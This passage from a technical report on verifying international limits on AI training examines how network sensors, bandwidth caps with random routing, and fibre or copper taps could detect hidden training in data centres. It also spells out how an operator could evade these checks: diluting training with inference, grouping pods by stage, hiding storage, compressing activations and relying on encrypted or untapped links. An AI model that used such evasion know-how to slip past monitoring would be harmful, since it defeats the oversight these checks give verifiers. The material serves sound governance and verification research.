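Neither padding nor smoothing removes the traffic between copies of the model. If the operator has declared that the copies are separate chatbots, steady traffic between them is as hard to explain as regular bursts. To hide which machines are exchanging data, the operator would have to send similar amounts between many other machines, which uses more bandwidth and makes the whole network look unlike ordinary serving. Otherwise, it would have to explain the links with a false declaration.

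An operator can also break up the rhythm by varying the amount of work in each step, so that the bursts no longer arrive at a steady rate. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested this against a detector that looks for the rhythm in a simulated data centre's electricity use. In small-scale training, the strongest version kept the accelerators just as busy but needed 93–267% more computation to reach the same result. If the same increase applied to a three-month run, it would take roughly six to eleven months on the same hardware.

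Making training steps uneven should work less well against a network sensor than against a power meter, because a network sensor records which machines exchanged data as well as when. Uneven steps would cause errors in a program like LLMPrism that uses pauses to find the boundaries between steps. But the same machines would still exchange data, and every exchange would still carry a full set of gradients.

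The operator can also mix training with inference. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) tested this, along with throttling and breaking up the update at the end of each step, against a classifier that uses physical signals from the hardware. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) used a classifier based on measurements reported by the chips. It made no errors on new, undisguised workloads from the nine GPUs it had learned from, and the researchers then tried training diluted with two to twenty times as much inference. Kimpson and colleagues cite a fall in accuracy for chip telemetry from 98.2% to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised workloads.

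Dilution wastes a lot of computing time if the inference is useless. With ten parts inference to one part training, an eleventh of the accelerators' time goes to training, so the operator would need 440,000 accelerators to finish as quickly as with 40,000 dedicated ones. But the inference could be work for paying customers. A company that already has 440,000 accelerators serving a popular chatbot could spread the training among them and give up about 9% of its capacity, plus whatever it loses by switching between the two jobs. The gradients would still have to travel between the copies of the model, but the network would already be busy with customers' traffic.

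## Limiting traffic so that large training becomes too slow

A verifier that can't reliably recognise training could instead make the network too slow for it with a bandwidth cap, an enforced limit on how much data may cross a link in a given time. If a pod's uplink has enough capacity for prompts and answers but not for gradients, padding or smoothing the traffic doesn't help the operator, because disguised gradients use at least as much bandwidth as plain ones. The verifier needs only a trustworthy device that counts bytes and holds back the excess, not a classifier.

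The cap has to be above what honest inference needs and far below what training needs. Most disagreement about caps is over the size of the gap between the two, which researchers keep narrowing by finding ways to train with less communication.

### From fixed sets of chips to capped cables

In January 2024, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, proposed building the limit into the chips. They were looking for ways to exempt some powerful chips from export controls, according to the subtitle of their proposal, which is reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes their "fixed set", in which chips exchange data quickly with others in their pod and very slowly with everything else. A buyer could use the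 pod but could not easily join many pods into a supercomputer.

The limit depends on the security of the chips, and O'Gara and colleagues point out that an operator might not have to break into many of them to get around it. Copies of a model only need to share their combined gradients, so a few compromised chips could relay these between pods that are supposed to be separate.

American export controls also relied on a speed limit for a time, with poor results. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* concludes that officials put too much weight on interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Manufacturers could understate the speed or sell chips whose speed the buyer could change later. A cap on a cable avoids this problem if the verifier controls the device that enforces the cap.

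The 128-chip pod that Scher and Thiergart proposed has a physical switch that caps its uplink at either 400 gigabits or 1 megabit a second. The method works with chips that operators already own, but inspectors need access to the building.

The lower figure comes from Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters that Meta trained on H100s. Its gradients take up about 810 gigabytes, and a training step lasted 6.2 seconds, so each pod would have to send about 131 gigabytes a second. A pod serving the same model might read 40,000 tokens a second. At 17 bits per token, that is 85 kilobytes a second, or about 1.5 million times less than training requires.

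Scher and Thiergart then assumed that a determined operator could exchange gradients a hundred times less often and compress them a hundredfold. Training would still require 13 megabytes a second. Their cap of 1 megabit (125 kilobytes) a second would slow this training about a hundredfold, while still allowing the 85 kilobytes of text.

At that speed, loading Llama into a pod would take 75 days, so they suggest switching to the fast setting briefly, perhaps once every 48 hours. An operator could exchange gradients then, but about 28,000 of Llama's training steps would fit between exchanges, and the low-communication methods they reviewed go no more than about 500.

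The cap slows training less when a model is split into a pipeline across pods, because the pods exchange activations instead of full sets of gradients. Scher and Thiergart consider a model 128 times deeper than Llama, spread across 128 pods. Their cap would let through 12.5 tokens a second, or 1,250 if the operator compressed the activations a hundredfold. They find that even with this compression, the pipeline would be about 2,000 times slower than Llama's training, which ran at 2.6 million tokens a second.

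That comparison overstates the cap's effect. A model 128 times the size of Llama needs about 128 times as much computation per token, so the same chips could train it at only about 20,000 tokens a second even on an unlimited network. Relative to that speed, the cap slows the compressed pipeline by a factor of about 16. The cap's effect therefore depends heavily on how far an operator can compress activations.

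### A cap combined with random routing

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design brief from August 2026, proposes a second obstacle for pipelines. The company sells verification technology, and when it published the brief, it had not built the design or had people try to defeat it. Claude, an AI research tool, produced the brief's numerical estimates. Their arithmetic is sound, but some of their assumptions are open to question.

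The design is meant to stop an operator from training a model much larger than those it may serve. Lucid Computing assumes that today's largest models have about 6 trillion parameters and that the operator wants to train one with 60 trillion. Each pod is a single rack of 72 NVIDIA accelerators, which has enough memory to serve the smaller model. Its uplink may carry at most 1 gigabit (125 megabytes) a second in each direction, averaged over a minute.

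A router sends each user's request to a random pod. Pods can't contact each other directly, and users can't choose which pod answers. This hardly matters to someone asking a chatbot a question, but it is a serious problem for a pod that has to send its activations to the pod holding the next layers.

The cap is about a thousand times higher than the one Scher and Thiergart suggested, mainly because it allows for faster pods, more overhead and images. A pod could read at most about 450,000 tokens a second, which is 5 or 6 megabytes a second of text, including generous overhead. Requests full of images could need 30 to 60 megabytes a second. If an operator agreed to handle only text, the verifier could cut the cap to a tenth and still leave the pod twice the capacity it needs.

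The verifier doesn't have to see prompts, answers or weights. If neither side trusts the other's equipment, each can put its own limiter on the same cable, and the stricter limit applies. Lucid Computing presents the design as a first phase that governments could deploy before network taps with replay, which it considers stronger but harder to build.

### Deriving the slowdown

Suppose the operator divides the 60-trillion-parameter model into S stages, each a set of consecutive layers that fits in one pod. A memory-efficient training recipe needs about eight bytes per parameter, or 480 terabytes in total. A pod has about 30 terabytes of fast memory, so the model needs 16 stages.

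With S stages, each training token's activations cross S − 1 boundaries on the forward pass, and its gradients cross them again on the backward pass. If each crossing carries b bytes, each token generates 2(S − 1) × b bytes of traffic. With 16,384 values of two bytes each, b is about 32 kilobytes, so 16 stages, which require 30 crossings, generate just under a megabyte per token.

The router multiplies that amount. If a fraction f of the pods hold the right stage, a delivery takes 1/f attempts on average, and each failed attempt uses up part of some pod's allowance. With 16 stages spread evenly across the pods, f is 1/16, and traffic rises from a megabyte per token to about 15 megabytes.

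Let β be the number of bytes a second that each pod may receive. At 125 megabytes a second, the pods can train on only about eight tokens a second each. Let τ be the speed without restrictions, which is 12,000 tokens a second per pod. The slowdown, I, is the ratio of the two speeds:

I ≥ τ × 2(S − 1) × b / (f × β)

I ≥ 12,000 × 30 × 32,000 / (1/16 × 125,000,000) ≈ 1,500

The result is a lower bound because the calculation leaves out failed machines and time spent waiting. The calculation also assumes that the routing penalty is unavoidable, based on an argument that Lucid Computing calls a heuristic.

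Compressing the activations reduces b. If the operator compresses them fourfold, the slowdown falls to about 370 times, close to the floor of 350 that the company advertises. Raising the cap tenfold, to 10 gigabits a second, divides the slowdown by ten, to about 150 times without compression and 37 with it.

A 370-fold slowdown would probably be enough to deter anyone. Training the 60-trillion-parameter model on 40 trillion tokens would normally take 440 racks three months. Under the cap, an operator with 10,000 racks (720,000 accelerators) would need about four years.

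### Training with little communication

The best-known methods for training over slow links belong to a family called DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training). Each copy of the model trains alone for H steps, then calculates how far its parameters have moved since the last exchange. The copies average these movements, apply the result and continue from the same parameters. Exchanging data once every H steps, instead of combining gradients after every step, reduces the traffic H-fold.

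The copies drift apart between exchanges, which wastes some of the computation. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates that drift wastes about 9% of the computation for a model with 250 billion parameters if the copies exchange data every 50 steps. Later versions send the update in parts while training continues, or compress it. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) puts the reduction in synchronisation at up to 500-fold in many cases, which could be enough for training over ordinary internet connections.

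These runs have grown quickly. *OpenDiLoCo* (2024) trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters over links of 127 to 935 megabits a second, and a run called INTELLECT-1 reached 10 billion parameters later that year. In 2025, a project called Psyche Consilience trained a 40-billion-parameter model on 1.2 trillion tokens over the internet. *DiLoCoX* (2025) reported pre-training a 107-billion-parameter model over a network with a speed of 1 gigabit a second, the same as Lucid Computing's cap.

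*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, March 2026) describes what was then the largest collaborative training run over the internet. Up to 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight accelerators, trained a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens. Their connections were limited to 500 megabits a second for downloads and 110 for uploads. They alternated between training for 20 minutes and exchanging updates for an average of 70 seconds, so the accelerators were training about 94.5% of the time.

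The participants training Covenant-72B compressed their updates by sending only the largest 64 of every 4,096 values. Each value sent took two bits, plus 12 bits to record its position. The 64 values therefore took 896 bits, about 146 times fewer than the 131,072 bits needed to send all 4,096 at 32 bits each. Each participant added what it had not sent to its next update, so small changes could accumulate until they were large enough to send.

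The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a data centre on nearly twice as many tokens. LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, however. By the rule of thumb used earlier, Covenant-72B also took about 250 times less computation than the trillion-parameter example. Still, the run makes one assumption in Lucid Computing's brief out of date, namely that the largest public runs of this kind reach about 10 billion parameters.

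Rahman calculated how bandwidth affects the hardware costs of an evader who spreads a training run across small, hidden sites, each with no more computing power than 16 H100s. A run of 10²⁵ operations would cost about $13 million with connections of 1 gigabit a second, $31 million at 100 megabits and $2.8 billion at 10 megabits. The first tenfold cut in speed raises the cost less than threefold, but the second raises it about ninetyfold.

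Rahman nevertheless advises against relying on bandwidth caps for hidden sites, because anyone can buy a fast internet connection and regulators can't audit every customer. That objection is much weaker for a declared data centre, where the verifier can put the limiter on the cable. But judging by his figures, a loose cap would probably do little to slow low-communication training, even if the operator can't get around it.

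Lucid Computing's cap may be too loose for a model that fits in one pod. The secret trillion-parameter model from the earlier example needs about 16 terabytes of memory for training, roughly half of what each rack has, so the operator could put a complete copy in every rack. At four bits per parameter, an update would be 500 gigabytes and could cross the uplink in about 67 minutes. The workers in *OpenDiLoCo* trained for about that long between exchanges.

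Random routing would hardly interfere, because every copy of the model needs the same averaged update and any pod that received a piece could use it. Lucid Computing says the cap and the router would still prevent such a run from using many pods efficiently, but this seems too optimistic.

The greater obstacle is the number of copies. Forty thousand accelerators would fill about 556 racks, and averaging hundreds of separately trained copies wastes much of their work. Rahman estimates that a run across 625 small sites, each holding a 250-billion-parameter model, would be about 15% as efficient as one cluster. At that rate, the secret run would need roughly seven times as much computation, which is expensive but far less than 350 times. Rahman also expects the loss from averaging to shrink as models grow.

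### When a model is too big for one pod

DiLoCo loses most of its advantage when a full copy of the model doesn't fit in a pod. Copies can delay exchanging gradients because each can keep training on slightly outdated parameters, but a pipeline stage can't process a token until it has the previous stage's output. A copy of the 60-trillion-parameter model would occupy 16 pods, so activations would have to cross the capped uplinks for every token, however rarely the copies synchronised.

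In SWARM, a training method from 2023, each machine holds only one stage of the model and sends its output to any available machine that holds the next stage, so the pipeline can route around slow or broken machines. SWARM was used to train a model with a billion parameters over links of less than 200 megabits a second. Random routing disrupts SWARM much more than DiLoCo, because Lucid Computing's router chooses from all the pods, including those that hold the wrong stage.

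A model's size alone doesn't protect against SWARM. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) recounts that SWARM's inventors found that pipeline training needs less communication relative to computation as models grow. Doubling the width of a layer roughly quadruples the computation but only doubles the activations it sends. Adding layers creates more boundaries, but it also makes the model slower for the pods to train even without the traffic limit. Without random routing, the formula gives a slowdown of about 94 times for the 60-trillion-parameter model, and doubling the number of layers hardly changes it.

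The bound depends heavily on the router and on how much an operator can compress activations. Lucid Computing allows for fourfold compression in its main estimate and eightfold in its most pessimistic one, and it describes eightfold compression as unproven for frontier training. Other researchers had already compressed activations much more than that in small models.

*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) used about hundredfold compression to train an 8.6-billion-parameter model in seven stages. People contributed 330 machines, mostly consumer graphics cards on home or office internet connections, and many joined or left during the 40-day run. The system processed 500 billion tokens at 63% of the efficiency of a centralised H100 cluster, and the final model was only slightly worse than a centrally trained one.

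*ResBM* (Aboudib, Brady and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of compressing activations 100- to 128-fold in models with up to 8 billion parameters. Every method made the model worse. With eight or more stages, the paper's own method raised the loss, a measure of prediction error, by about 0.24 to 0.30 nats, so the model gave the correct next token about 21–26% less probability on average. The method used in *Agora* did worse in these tests, and the gap grew as training continued.

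If hundredfold compression worked on the 60-trillion-parameter model, the cap would slow training by a factor of about 15 instead of 1,500. The operator with 10,000 racks could then finish in about two months, although the model would be worse than one trained normally. Nobody has shown that this compression works on a model 7,000 times larger than the one in *Agora*, and making up for the lost quality might take far more computation. Even so, Lucid Computing's minimum slowdown of 350 times depends on an assumption about what operators won't be able to do, and research already gives some reason to doubt it.

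### How an operator could weaken the bound

An operator that decides which pods share a router could also try to defeat the random routing by giving each router pods that all hold the same stage. Any pod the router picks will then be correct, so f becomes 1. Lucid Computing considers this the most important weakness in its design, and calculates that the slowdown could fall to a factor of about 25 with fourfold compression.

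Its remedy is for an auditor to assign pods to routers at random and reshuffle them regularly. To restore the arrangement, the operator would have to move 14 to 30 terabytes into each pod over the capped link, which would take 30 to 70 hours. With weekly reshuffles, the operator would spend between a fifth and two-fifths of its time moving data.

Random routing can overload some pods while others are idle, so to help honest users, Lucid Computing suggests letting a busy pod leave the pool for perhaps ten seconds. This creates another possible loophole, because an operator could withdraw every pod except those holding the stage it wanted to reach. A strict limit on absences would largely prevent this. If no more than a tenth of the pods could be absent at once, the operator's chance of reaching the right stage would rise only from 6.3% to 6.9%.

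Hidden storage would help the operator more. Doubling the usable memory in each pod halves the number of stages and doubles the chance that a random delivery reaches the right stage. The slowdown therefore falls from about 1,500 times to 350. Four of the largest solid-state drives on sale could hold all 480 terabytes needed to train the model, though the accelerators would often wait for data. Lucid Computing therefore wants operators to declare the storage in each pod, with a cap on the amount and physical inspections to check it.

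Memory limits may also help outside declared data centres. Rahman recommends that operators register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, even if it has little computing power. He estimates that this would raise the cost of an illicit run of 10²⁵ operations by about half. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters might be enough to address distributed training, with reducing the maximum cluster size as the fallback.

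The table below applies the formula to the 60-trillion-parameter model. It shows only the slowdown from communication and does not account for any loss in quality.

| Conditions | No compression | Fourfold compression | Hundredfold compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucid Computing's design as specified | 1,500 times | 370 times | 15 times |
| Cap ten times looser | 150 times | 37 times | 1.5 times |
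| Usable memory in each pod doubled | 350 times | 90 times | 3.5 times |
| Operator groups pods by stage | 94 times | 25 times | None |

The table's figures are also for an operator that wants a model ten times larger than any it may serve. If the model were only twice as large, about four pods could hold a complete copy, and a random delivery would reach the right stage about a third of the time. Training would then be about 300 times slower without compression and about 75 times slower with fourfold compression.

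The cap doesn't slow training that stays inside one pod. Lucid Computing says that its estimates don't cover smaller models, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning within a pod, and leaves these to a later phase that uses replay. This gap may matter more if developers come to use most of their training computation to generate synthetic data for a model to learn from, as Scher and Thiergart warn they might. Generating that data is inference, so the operator could do it in capped pods without any slowdown.

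### What the cap costs honest users

Random routing makes long conversations and AI agents more expensive to run. A chatbot normally keeps its intermediate calculations from earlier in a conversation, so it only processes what is new. If each request goes to a random pod, the user's software has to resend the entire conversation, and the new pod has to process it from the beginning.

Suppose an agent starts with 100,000 tokens of instructions and code and makes 50 requests, adding 1,000 tokens before each request after the first. A pod that kept its earlier calculations would process about 150,000 input tokens in total. With random routing, the pods would process about 6.2 million, roughly 40 times as many. Lucid Computing includes the repeated text when it sets the cap, so the uplink could carry it, but the operator would still have to pay for the extra computation. The company says the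 effect on performance needs more research.

Developers would also have to turn each pod into what Lucid Computing calls a "pure inference appliance". A model inside the pod could output a web search query or a program, but a machine outside the pod would have to run it and send back the result as a new request. The company expects ordinary text services to adapt fairly easily, but expects much more disruption for researchers who debug models interactively, install their own software or read directly from large data stores.

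Updating a model would also be slow, since six terabytes of weights would take more than 13 hours to enter a pod at 1 gigabit a second. Occasionally switching to a faster setting, as Scher and Thiergart suggest, would shorten the wait but also give the operator a chance to move forbidden data. Their much tighter cap could rule out services that produce images, audio or video, so they suggest putting these in separate pods with extra oversight.

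An operator with permission to train large models couldn't do so on capped pods. It would need other clusters with fast links, and the verifier would need another way to monitor those clusters.

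## Where a tap can sit and what it misses

On clusters permitted to train large models, the verifier has to let the traffic through and copy it for inspection. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) estimates what this would take at each level of the network. The estimates rest on data sheets, published experiments and retail prices, because nobody has yet built a working system.

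### How a tap copies a link

Links longer than a few metres usually run over optical fibre. The simplest tap is a passive splitter, a pair of fibres fused together so that a fixed share of the light crosses from one to the other. Most of the light continues to its destination, and the rest goes to the verifier's detector. A splitter has no electronics, so it adds no noticeable delay. It also can't change the data, which should reassure an operator who worries that the verifier might insert something into a training run.

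An active tap sits in the link, receives the signal, copies the data and sends out a new signal. It can delay or rewrite messages, which an active warden needs to do. It also adds delay, and if it breaks, it cuts the link.

Copper cables, which carry most of the traffic over short distances, don't allow passive splitting at these speeds. On the newest links, the electrical signal can lose up to 45 decibels, leaving about 1/30,000 of its power. The receiving chip has to do a lot of processing to recover the data, and a tap would have to do the same.

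Cankaya considers two ways to tap copper. The switch maker could redesign its chip to copy some of the data passing through, which would add no delay. Or engineers could insert a retimer, a chip that cleans up and resends the signal, modified to output a copy as well. Current retimers add about 60 nanoseconds of delay each, and newer ones will probably add more. Either method needs a manufacturer's cooperation and at least a year of preparation. Both also make the verifier depend on a chip maker again, which off-chip verification is meant to avoid.

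A processor behind each tap records the time, computes a short fingerprint of the data (a hash commitment) and signs the result. An FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be configured after manufacture, can do this at 400 gigabits per second using less than a quarter of its capacity.

Stock exchanges already use similar equipment, because regulators want complete, precisely timed records of traders who may be trying to hide what they do. Deutsche Börse, the German exchange operator, has disclosed that it uses dozens of these devices. One commercial model records a 100-gigabit link and measures time in steps of 100 trillionths of a second. But an exchange monitors traders on a network it controls, while a verifier would be monitoring a data-centre operator on the operator's own network. The exchanges' experience is therefore better evidence that the electronics work than that the installation would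 be secure.

### Six positions

The costs below are for parts, as a share of the whole facility's cost. They exclude the physical security that would stop an operator from bypassing the taps.

| Position | What a tap there can record | What it misses | Cost of parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplinks from the building | Prompts, answers, staff logins, files moving in and out | Anything that stays inside | Below 0.01% |
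| Storage links | Models and training data loaded, checkpoints saved | Extra use of a model already loaded | 0.3–0.5%, or 0.6–0.8% with new optics |
| Links between pods | Gradients and other exchanges between pods | Work that fits in one pod | About 0.2% |
| Optical links inside a pod | Exchanges between servers or racks | Work that fits in one server or rack | Up to about 1.5% |
| Copper links inside a rack | Exchanges between individual accelerators | Work on a single accelerator | No estimate |
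| The chip's own connections | Data and instructions entering or leaving the chip | Calculations inside the chip | No estimate |

A tap at one level also records traffic on its way to higher levels, but misses traffic that stays below it. If a data centre uses the same switches for storage and outside traffic, the verifier will find it harder to tell which path each message took.

### The edge of the building

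Cankaya's example is a unit of 32 servers with eight H100-class accelerators each, for a total of 256 accelerators. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has published the speeds at which its servers read prompts and write answers. Scaled up to 32 servers, DeepSeek's arrangement would have six reading prompts and 26 writing answers. Each writing server produces about 14,800 tokens a second, so the unit would produce about 385,000.

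A token of text takes only a few bytes, but a common format for streaming answers adds labels to every token. It uses 228 characters to deliver the single word "Hello", which Cankaya rounds up to 250 bytes. The unit therefore sends

385,000 × 250 bytes ≈ 96 megabytes a second ≈ 0.77 gigabits a second.

Incoming prompts add less than 2 megabytes a second. An ordinary 10-gigabit network card could handle all of this.

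A data centre with 200,000 accelerators has about 780 such units, which together send 600 gigabits a second. Cankaya had no data on what else crosses the edge of a large AI data centre, so he multiplied this total by 100. Tapping that much traffic would take 150 FPGAs at $5,000 each and 300 transceivers (modules that convert between light and electrical signals) at $450 each, for a total of $885,000. Colossus 1, a data centre of about this size owned by the AI company xAI, cost about $9.3 billion. The taps would add about 0.01% to that, or less if the real traffic is lighter, so the verifier can afford to record everything.

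Active taps are practical here because users already wait 10 to 100 milliseconds for each token and wouldn't notice a small extra delay. Reliability matters more, because a broken tap on the example unit's only uplink would stop all its revenue, about $67,000 a day at $2 per million tokens.

Cankaya argues that perfect taps at the edge would make all other taps unnecessary, since every instruction to the accelerators and every result has to cross the edge. This is true if the verifier aims to stop the operator from using a secret model outside the building. It is less convincing if the agreement forbids the training itself. An operator could bring in the code and data for a secret run among permitted files, train for months and leave the weights on a drive inside. If the operator later abandoned the agreement, it could disconnect the taps and take the model. The verifier would want to know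 about the training long before that, so it has a reason to put taps inside the building too.

### Storage links

Cankaya makes storage links the next priority after the edge. The storage network of Cankaya's 256-accelerator unit can carry 25.6 terabits a second, but usually carries far less. In a storage system that DeepSeek has described, traffic averages about 3 gigabytes a second and peaks at about 40. Cankaya assumes that several units would share processors with enough capacity for 12% of the maximum, about twice the average, so the operator would have to avoid loading models everywhere at once. The taps would keep fingerprints of all the data rather than the data itself, which would take at least as much storage as the data centre already has.

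Cankaya gives two costs for these taps, 0.3–0.5% in the main text and 0.6–0.75% in an appendix. The lower figure matches the listed parts. Processors cost $15,000 to $30,000 per unit and detectors another $20,000 to $30,000, or 0.3–0.5% of the unit's $12 million price in total. If the storage network has no suitable fibre, replacing the optics adds about $40,000 and raises the total to 0.6–0.8%. The table above uses these recalculated figures.

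A storage tap could catch an operator loading an undeclared model or saving a suspiciously large checkpoint. It wouldn't detect a declared model doing extra, undeclared work. An operator training a model in secret also has some freedom to avoid storage, for instance by keeping checkpoints in the memory of other servers, but would risk losing progress in a power cut.

### Sampling the links between pods

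The same 256-accelerator unit can have 256 links to other units, each carrying 400 gigabits a second in each direction:

256 × 400 gigabits × 2 = 204.8 terabits a second.

That is about 270,000 times the traffic at its edge. Recording all of it for just one of the 780 units would fill more than two million one-terabyte drives a day.

Cankaya therefore proposes putting a passive splitter on every link but examining only one link at a time. The split-off fibres lead to an optical circuit switch, a device that steers light from one fibre to another without converting it to electrical signals. The switch connects a randomly chosen link to an FPGA, and the operator can't tell which link the verifier is watching. The parts cost about $25,000 per unit, or 0.2% of the unit's price, and would capture about 0.01% of the traffic.

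A sample that small is enough to catch ordinary training. The gradients of a trillion-parameter model take up two terabytes, or two million one-megabyte pieces. A recorder that kept one piece in 10,000 at random would catch about 200 in every training step. But the proposed switch monitors one link for a while and then another, so its samples are less evenly spread. It would probably miss something the operator sent once over a single link, because it would be monitoring one of the other 255. Sampling works much better against gradient exchanges, which use many links for months, than against a single delivery of weights.

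The recorder also has to keep more than fingerprints, because rerunning a calculation on accelerators often gives slightly different numbers, and the smallest difference changes a fingerprint completely. Cankaya suggests storing the sampled data itself. If the links were always full, a 0.01% sample would be about 220 terabytes a day per unit, and the $25,000 doesn't include the drives. Real links are often idle, so the true amount should be smaller, but storage may limit the sampling rate more than the optics do.

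Equipping the world's data centres could take years. Cankaya's count of the parts needed starts from the 15 million H100-equivalents estimated for early 2026, but its totals correspond to the 100 million forecast for 2027. The larger stock would need about 390,000 optical circuit switches and the smaller one about 59,000. Manufacturers made about 10,000 in 2023, and one forecast puts annual output above 50,000 by 2029. At 50,000 a year, equipping the 2027 stock would take nearly eight years. The count probably overstates the need, because a new accelerator does the work of several H100s without needing several times as many links. Even so, Cankaya expects a treaty to start with taps at the edge, add storage taps within about a year, and take several years to reach the links between accelerators.

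### How much light a link can spare

A passive splitter works only if both the original link and the tap get enough light. Engineers measure losses in decibels, which add up along the link. A loss of three decibels removes about half the light.

The standard for a common 400-gigabit link over single-mode fibre, which has a core so narrow that light can take only one path, allows about 3 decibels of loss. Four connectors at 0.35 decibels and 100 metres of fibre use 1.44 of these, leaving 1.56. A 90/10 splitter passes on 90% of the light, which costs

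10 × log₁₀(1/0.9) ≈ 0.46 decibels.

Imperfections in the splitter may add another 0.2 decibels of loss, and the two joints that attach it may add 0.1. The tap's total loss is then 0.76 decibels, which leaves 0.8 in reserve, so the link should still work.

A 90/10 splitter gives the tap 10% of the link's light. A typical transmitter sends one to two milliwatts per channel, so the tap receives 0.1 to 0.2 milliwatts. One of the more sensitive detectors in Cankaya's survey needs about 0.11 milliwatts, so the light from the weakest transmitters would be slightly too dim for it. A 95/5 splitter takes less light from the link but gives the tap half as much, so the verifier would need a more sensitive kind of detector, which manufacturers already build into long-distance equipment. Links with twice the signalling rate are harder to tap because the best published detector for them needs about three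 times as much light. A tap on one of these links would probably need an amplifier.

These calculations are for a typical link. Cankaya cites measurements from Meta's data centres in which some links received far less light than most, and concludes that even a half-decibel loss would cause more failures across a large network. Since a brief dropout can interrupt a training run on thousands of accelerators, operators have a legitimate reason to object.

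Many shorter links use multimode fibre, whose wider core lets light take several paths at once. It works with cheaper lasers but tolerates less signal loss. A passive tap would fit only with a 95/5 splitter and direct cables that avoid intermediate connectors, and the tap's faint signal would be very hard to use because no suitable amplifier exists at the wavelength these links use. Operators can solve this by switching one level of the network to single-mode fibre. Cankaya estimates the cost at about 0.1% of the facility's total if the operator plans the switch from the start, and about 1% if it has to replace existing equipment. The industry is moving to single-mode fibre anyway, as multimode fibre reaches its speed limits.

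Google's TPU pods present a different difficulty because their links have little light to spare for a tap. Each fibre carries light of the same wavelength in both directions, and the parts that separate the two directions absorb some of it. The optical circuit switches that connect the pod account for much of the remaining loss the links can tolerate. Replacing the two-way optics with ordinary pairs of fibres would leave enough light for a tap, but would roughly double the number of switch ports the pod needs.

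Newer switches may limit the options further. The Decoder's *GTC 2026* reports that NVIDIA's Spectrum-6 switch has built-in optics instead of removable transceivers. A verifier could still put a splitter on the fibre, but nobody could swap in transceivers that suit a tap.

### Copper racks and very large pods

The accelerators inside NVIDIA's largest racks communicate over copper. The Decoder reports 5,000 copper cables in the Vera Rubin NVL72, a 72-accelerator rack that NVIDIA says is now in full production. A verifier with only passive optical taps can't see traffic that stays inside the rack.

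Whether that matters depends on how much one rack can do. The earlier estimate that a 72-accelerator rack would take about 130 years to train a trillion-parameter model was based on the speed of an H100. NVIDIA lists a peak training speed of 35 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations a second for each Rubin accelerator. If developers could train such a model with four-bit numbers at 40% of that peak, one Rubin rack would need just under four years.

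Cankaya warns about a larger system, NVL576, that could supposedly train a frontier model in a single rack. NVIDIA has since given that name to a different machine. In 2025, Data Center Dynamics described NVL576 as one 600-kilowatt rack, due in the second half of 2027, with 144 accelerators of four pieces of silicon each. Heise's *Kyber Rack* explains that the 576 in the name was the number of pieces. The 144-accelerator rack is now called Kyber. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia*, report that NVL576 now means eight racks of 72 accelerators each, with copper inside the racks and optical links between them. They expect NVIDIA to make only a few, for testing.

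Kyber itself may be late. The research firm SemiAnalysis attributes the delay to a circuit board, according to James (2026) in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*. The Next Web's *Nvidia's Kyber AI rack slips to 2028* explains that the board connects the rack's chips and is hard to manufacture. NVIDIA replied that its roadmap was intact.

The next table gives the estimated time each system would take to complete the trillion-parameter run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations at 40% of peak speed. The Rubin figure assumes four-bit training, and the others assume eight-bit.

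| System | Accelerators | Links inside it | Time for the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | Copper | 3.8 years |
| Kyber rack | 144 | Copper | 1.9 years |
| NVL576, as now planned | 576 | Copper within racks, fibre between them | 6 months |
| Google's seventh-generation TPU pod | 9,216 | Copper within small groups, two-way fibre between them | 12 weeks |

For now, the TPU pod is the larger blind spot, because a frontier run can fit inside one. Taps on the links between pods would miss such a run, so a verifier would have to detect it with the edge and storage taps or persuade Google to change the pod's optics.

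A copper rack is too slow for a frontier run today, but it can handle smaller jobs such as fine-tuning. By these figures, the capacity hidden in a rack of 72 accelerators has grown about 35-fold since the H100, partly because newer racks use less precise numbers. A verifier that leaves copper racks untapped would need to review that decision with each new generation of chips.

### Encrypted traffic

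How much trouble encryption causes a verifier that needs to read the traffic depends on who holds the keys.

The operator usually holds the keys to encrypted traffic at the edge of the building. Encryption between a user and an AI service often ends at the company's own servers before the traffic reaches the data centre. Where it continues into the building, the operator can store the keys and reveal them, under supervision, once a conversation is over. The operator can do the same for most encryption inside the building.

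In confidential computing, the chip encrypts a customer's program and data before sending them out, and keeps the keys in its own hardware so that even the server's owner can't read them. If the chip deletes its keys after each session, neither the operator nor the manufacturer can decrypt a tap's recording later.

In April 2026, Cankaya treated encryption as a minor problem because most large AI clusters didn't encrypt the links between accelerators. Google's TPUs and the accelerators from Amazon and AMD lacked this encryption, and on older NVIDIA chips confidential computing slowed data transfer. Cankaya expected fast confidential computing to arrive with NVIDIA's Rubin generation at the earliest.

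That generation has arrived with the Vera Rubin NVL72, which, VentureBeat reports, encrypts every internal connection, including all the links between its accelerators. StorageReview describes it as the first rack to offer confidential computing across the whole system. Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave and IBM Cloud are among the cloud companies adopting NVIDIA's version, according to Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*. NVIDIA's software can also encrypt network traffic at up to 800 gigabits a second. It is unclear how often operators will turn these features on, especially for their own training runs.

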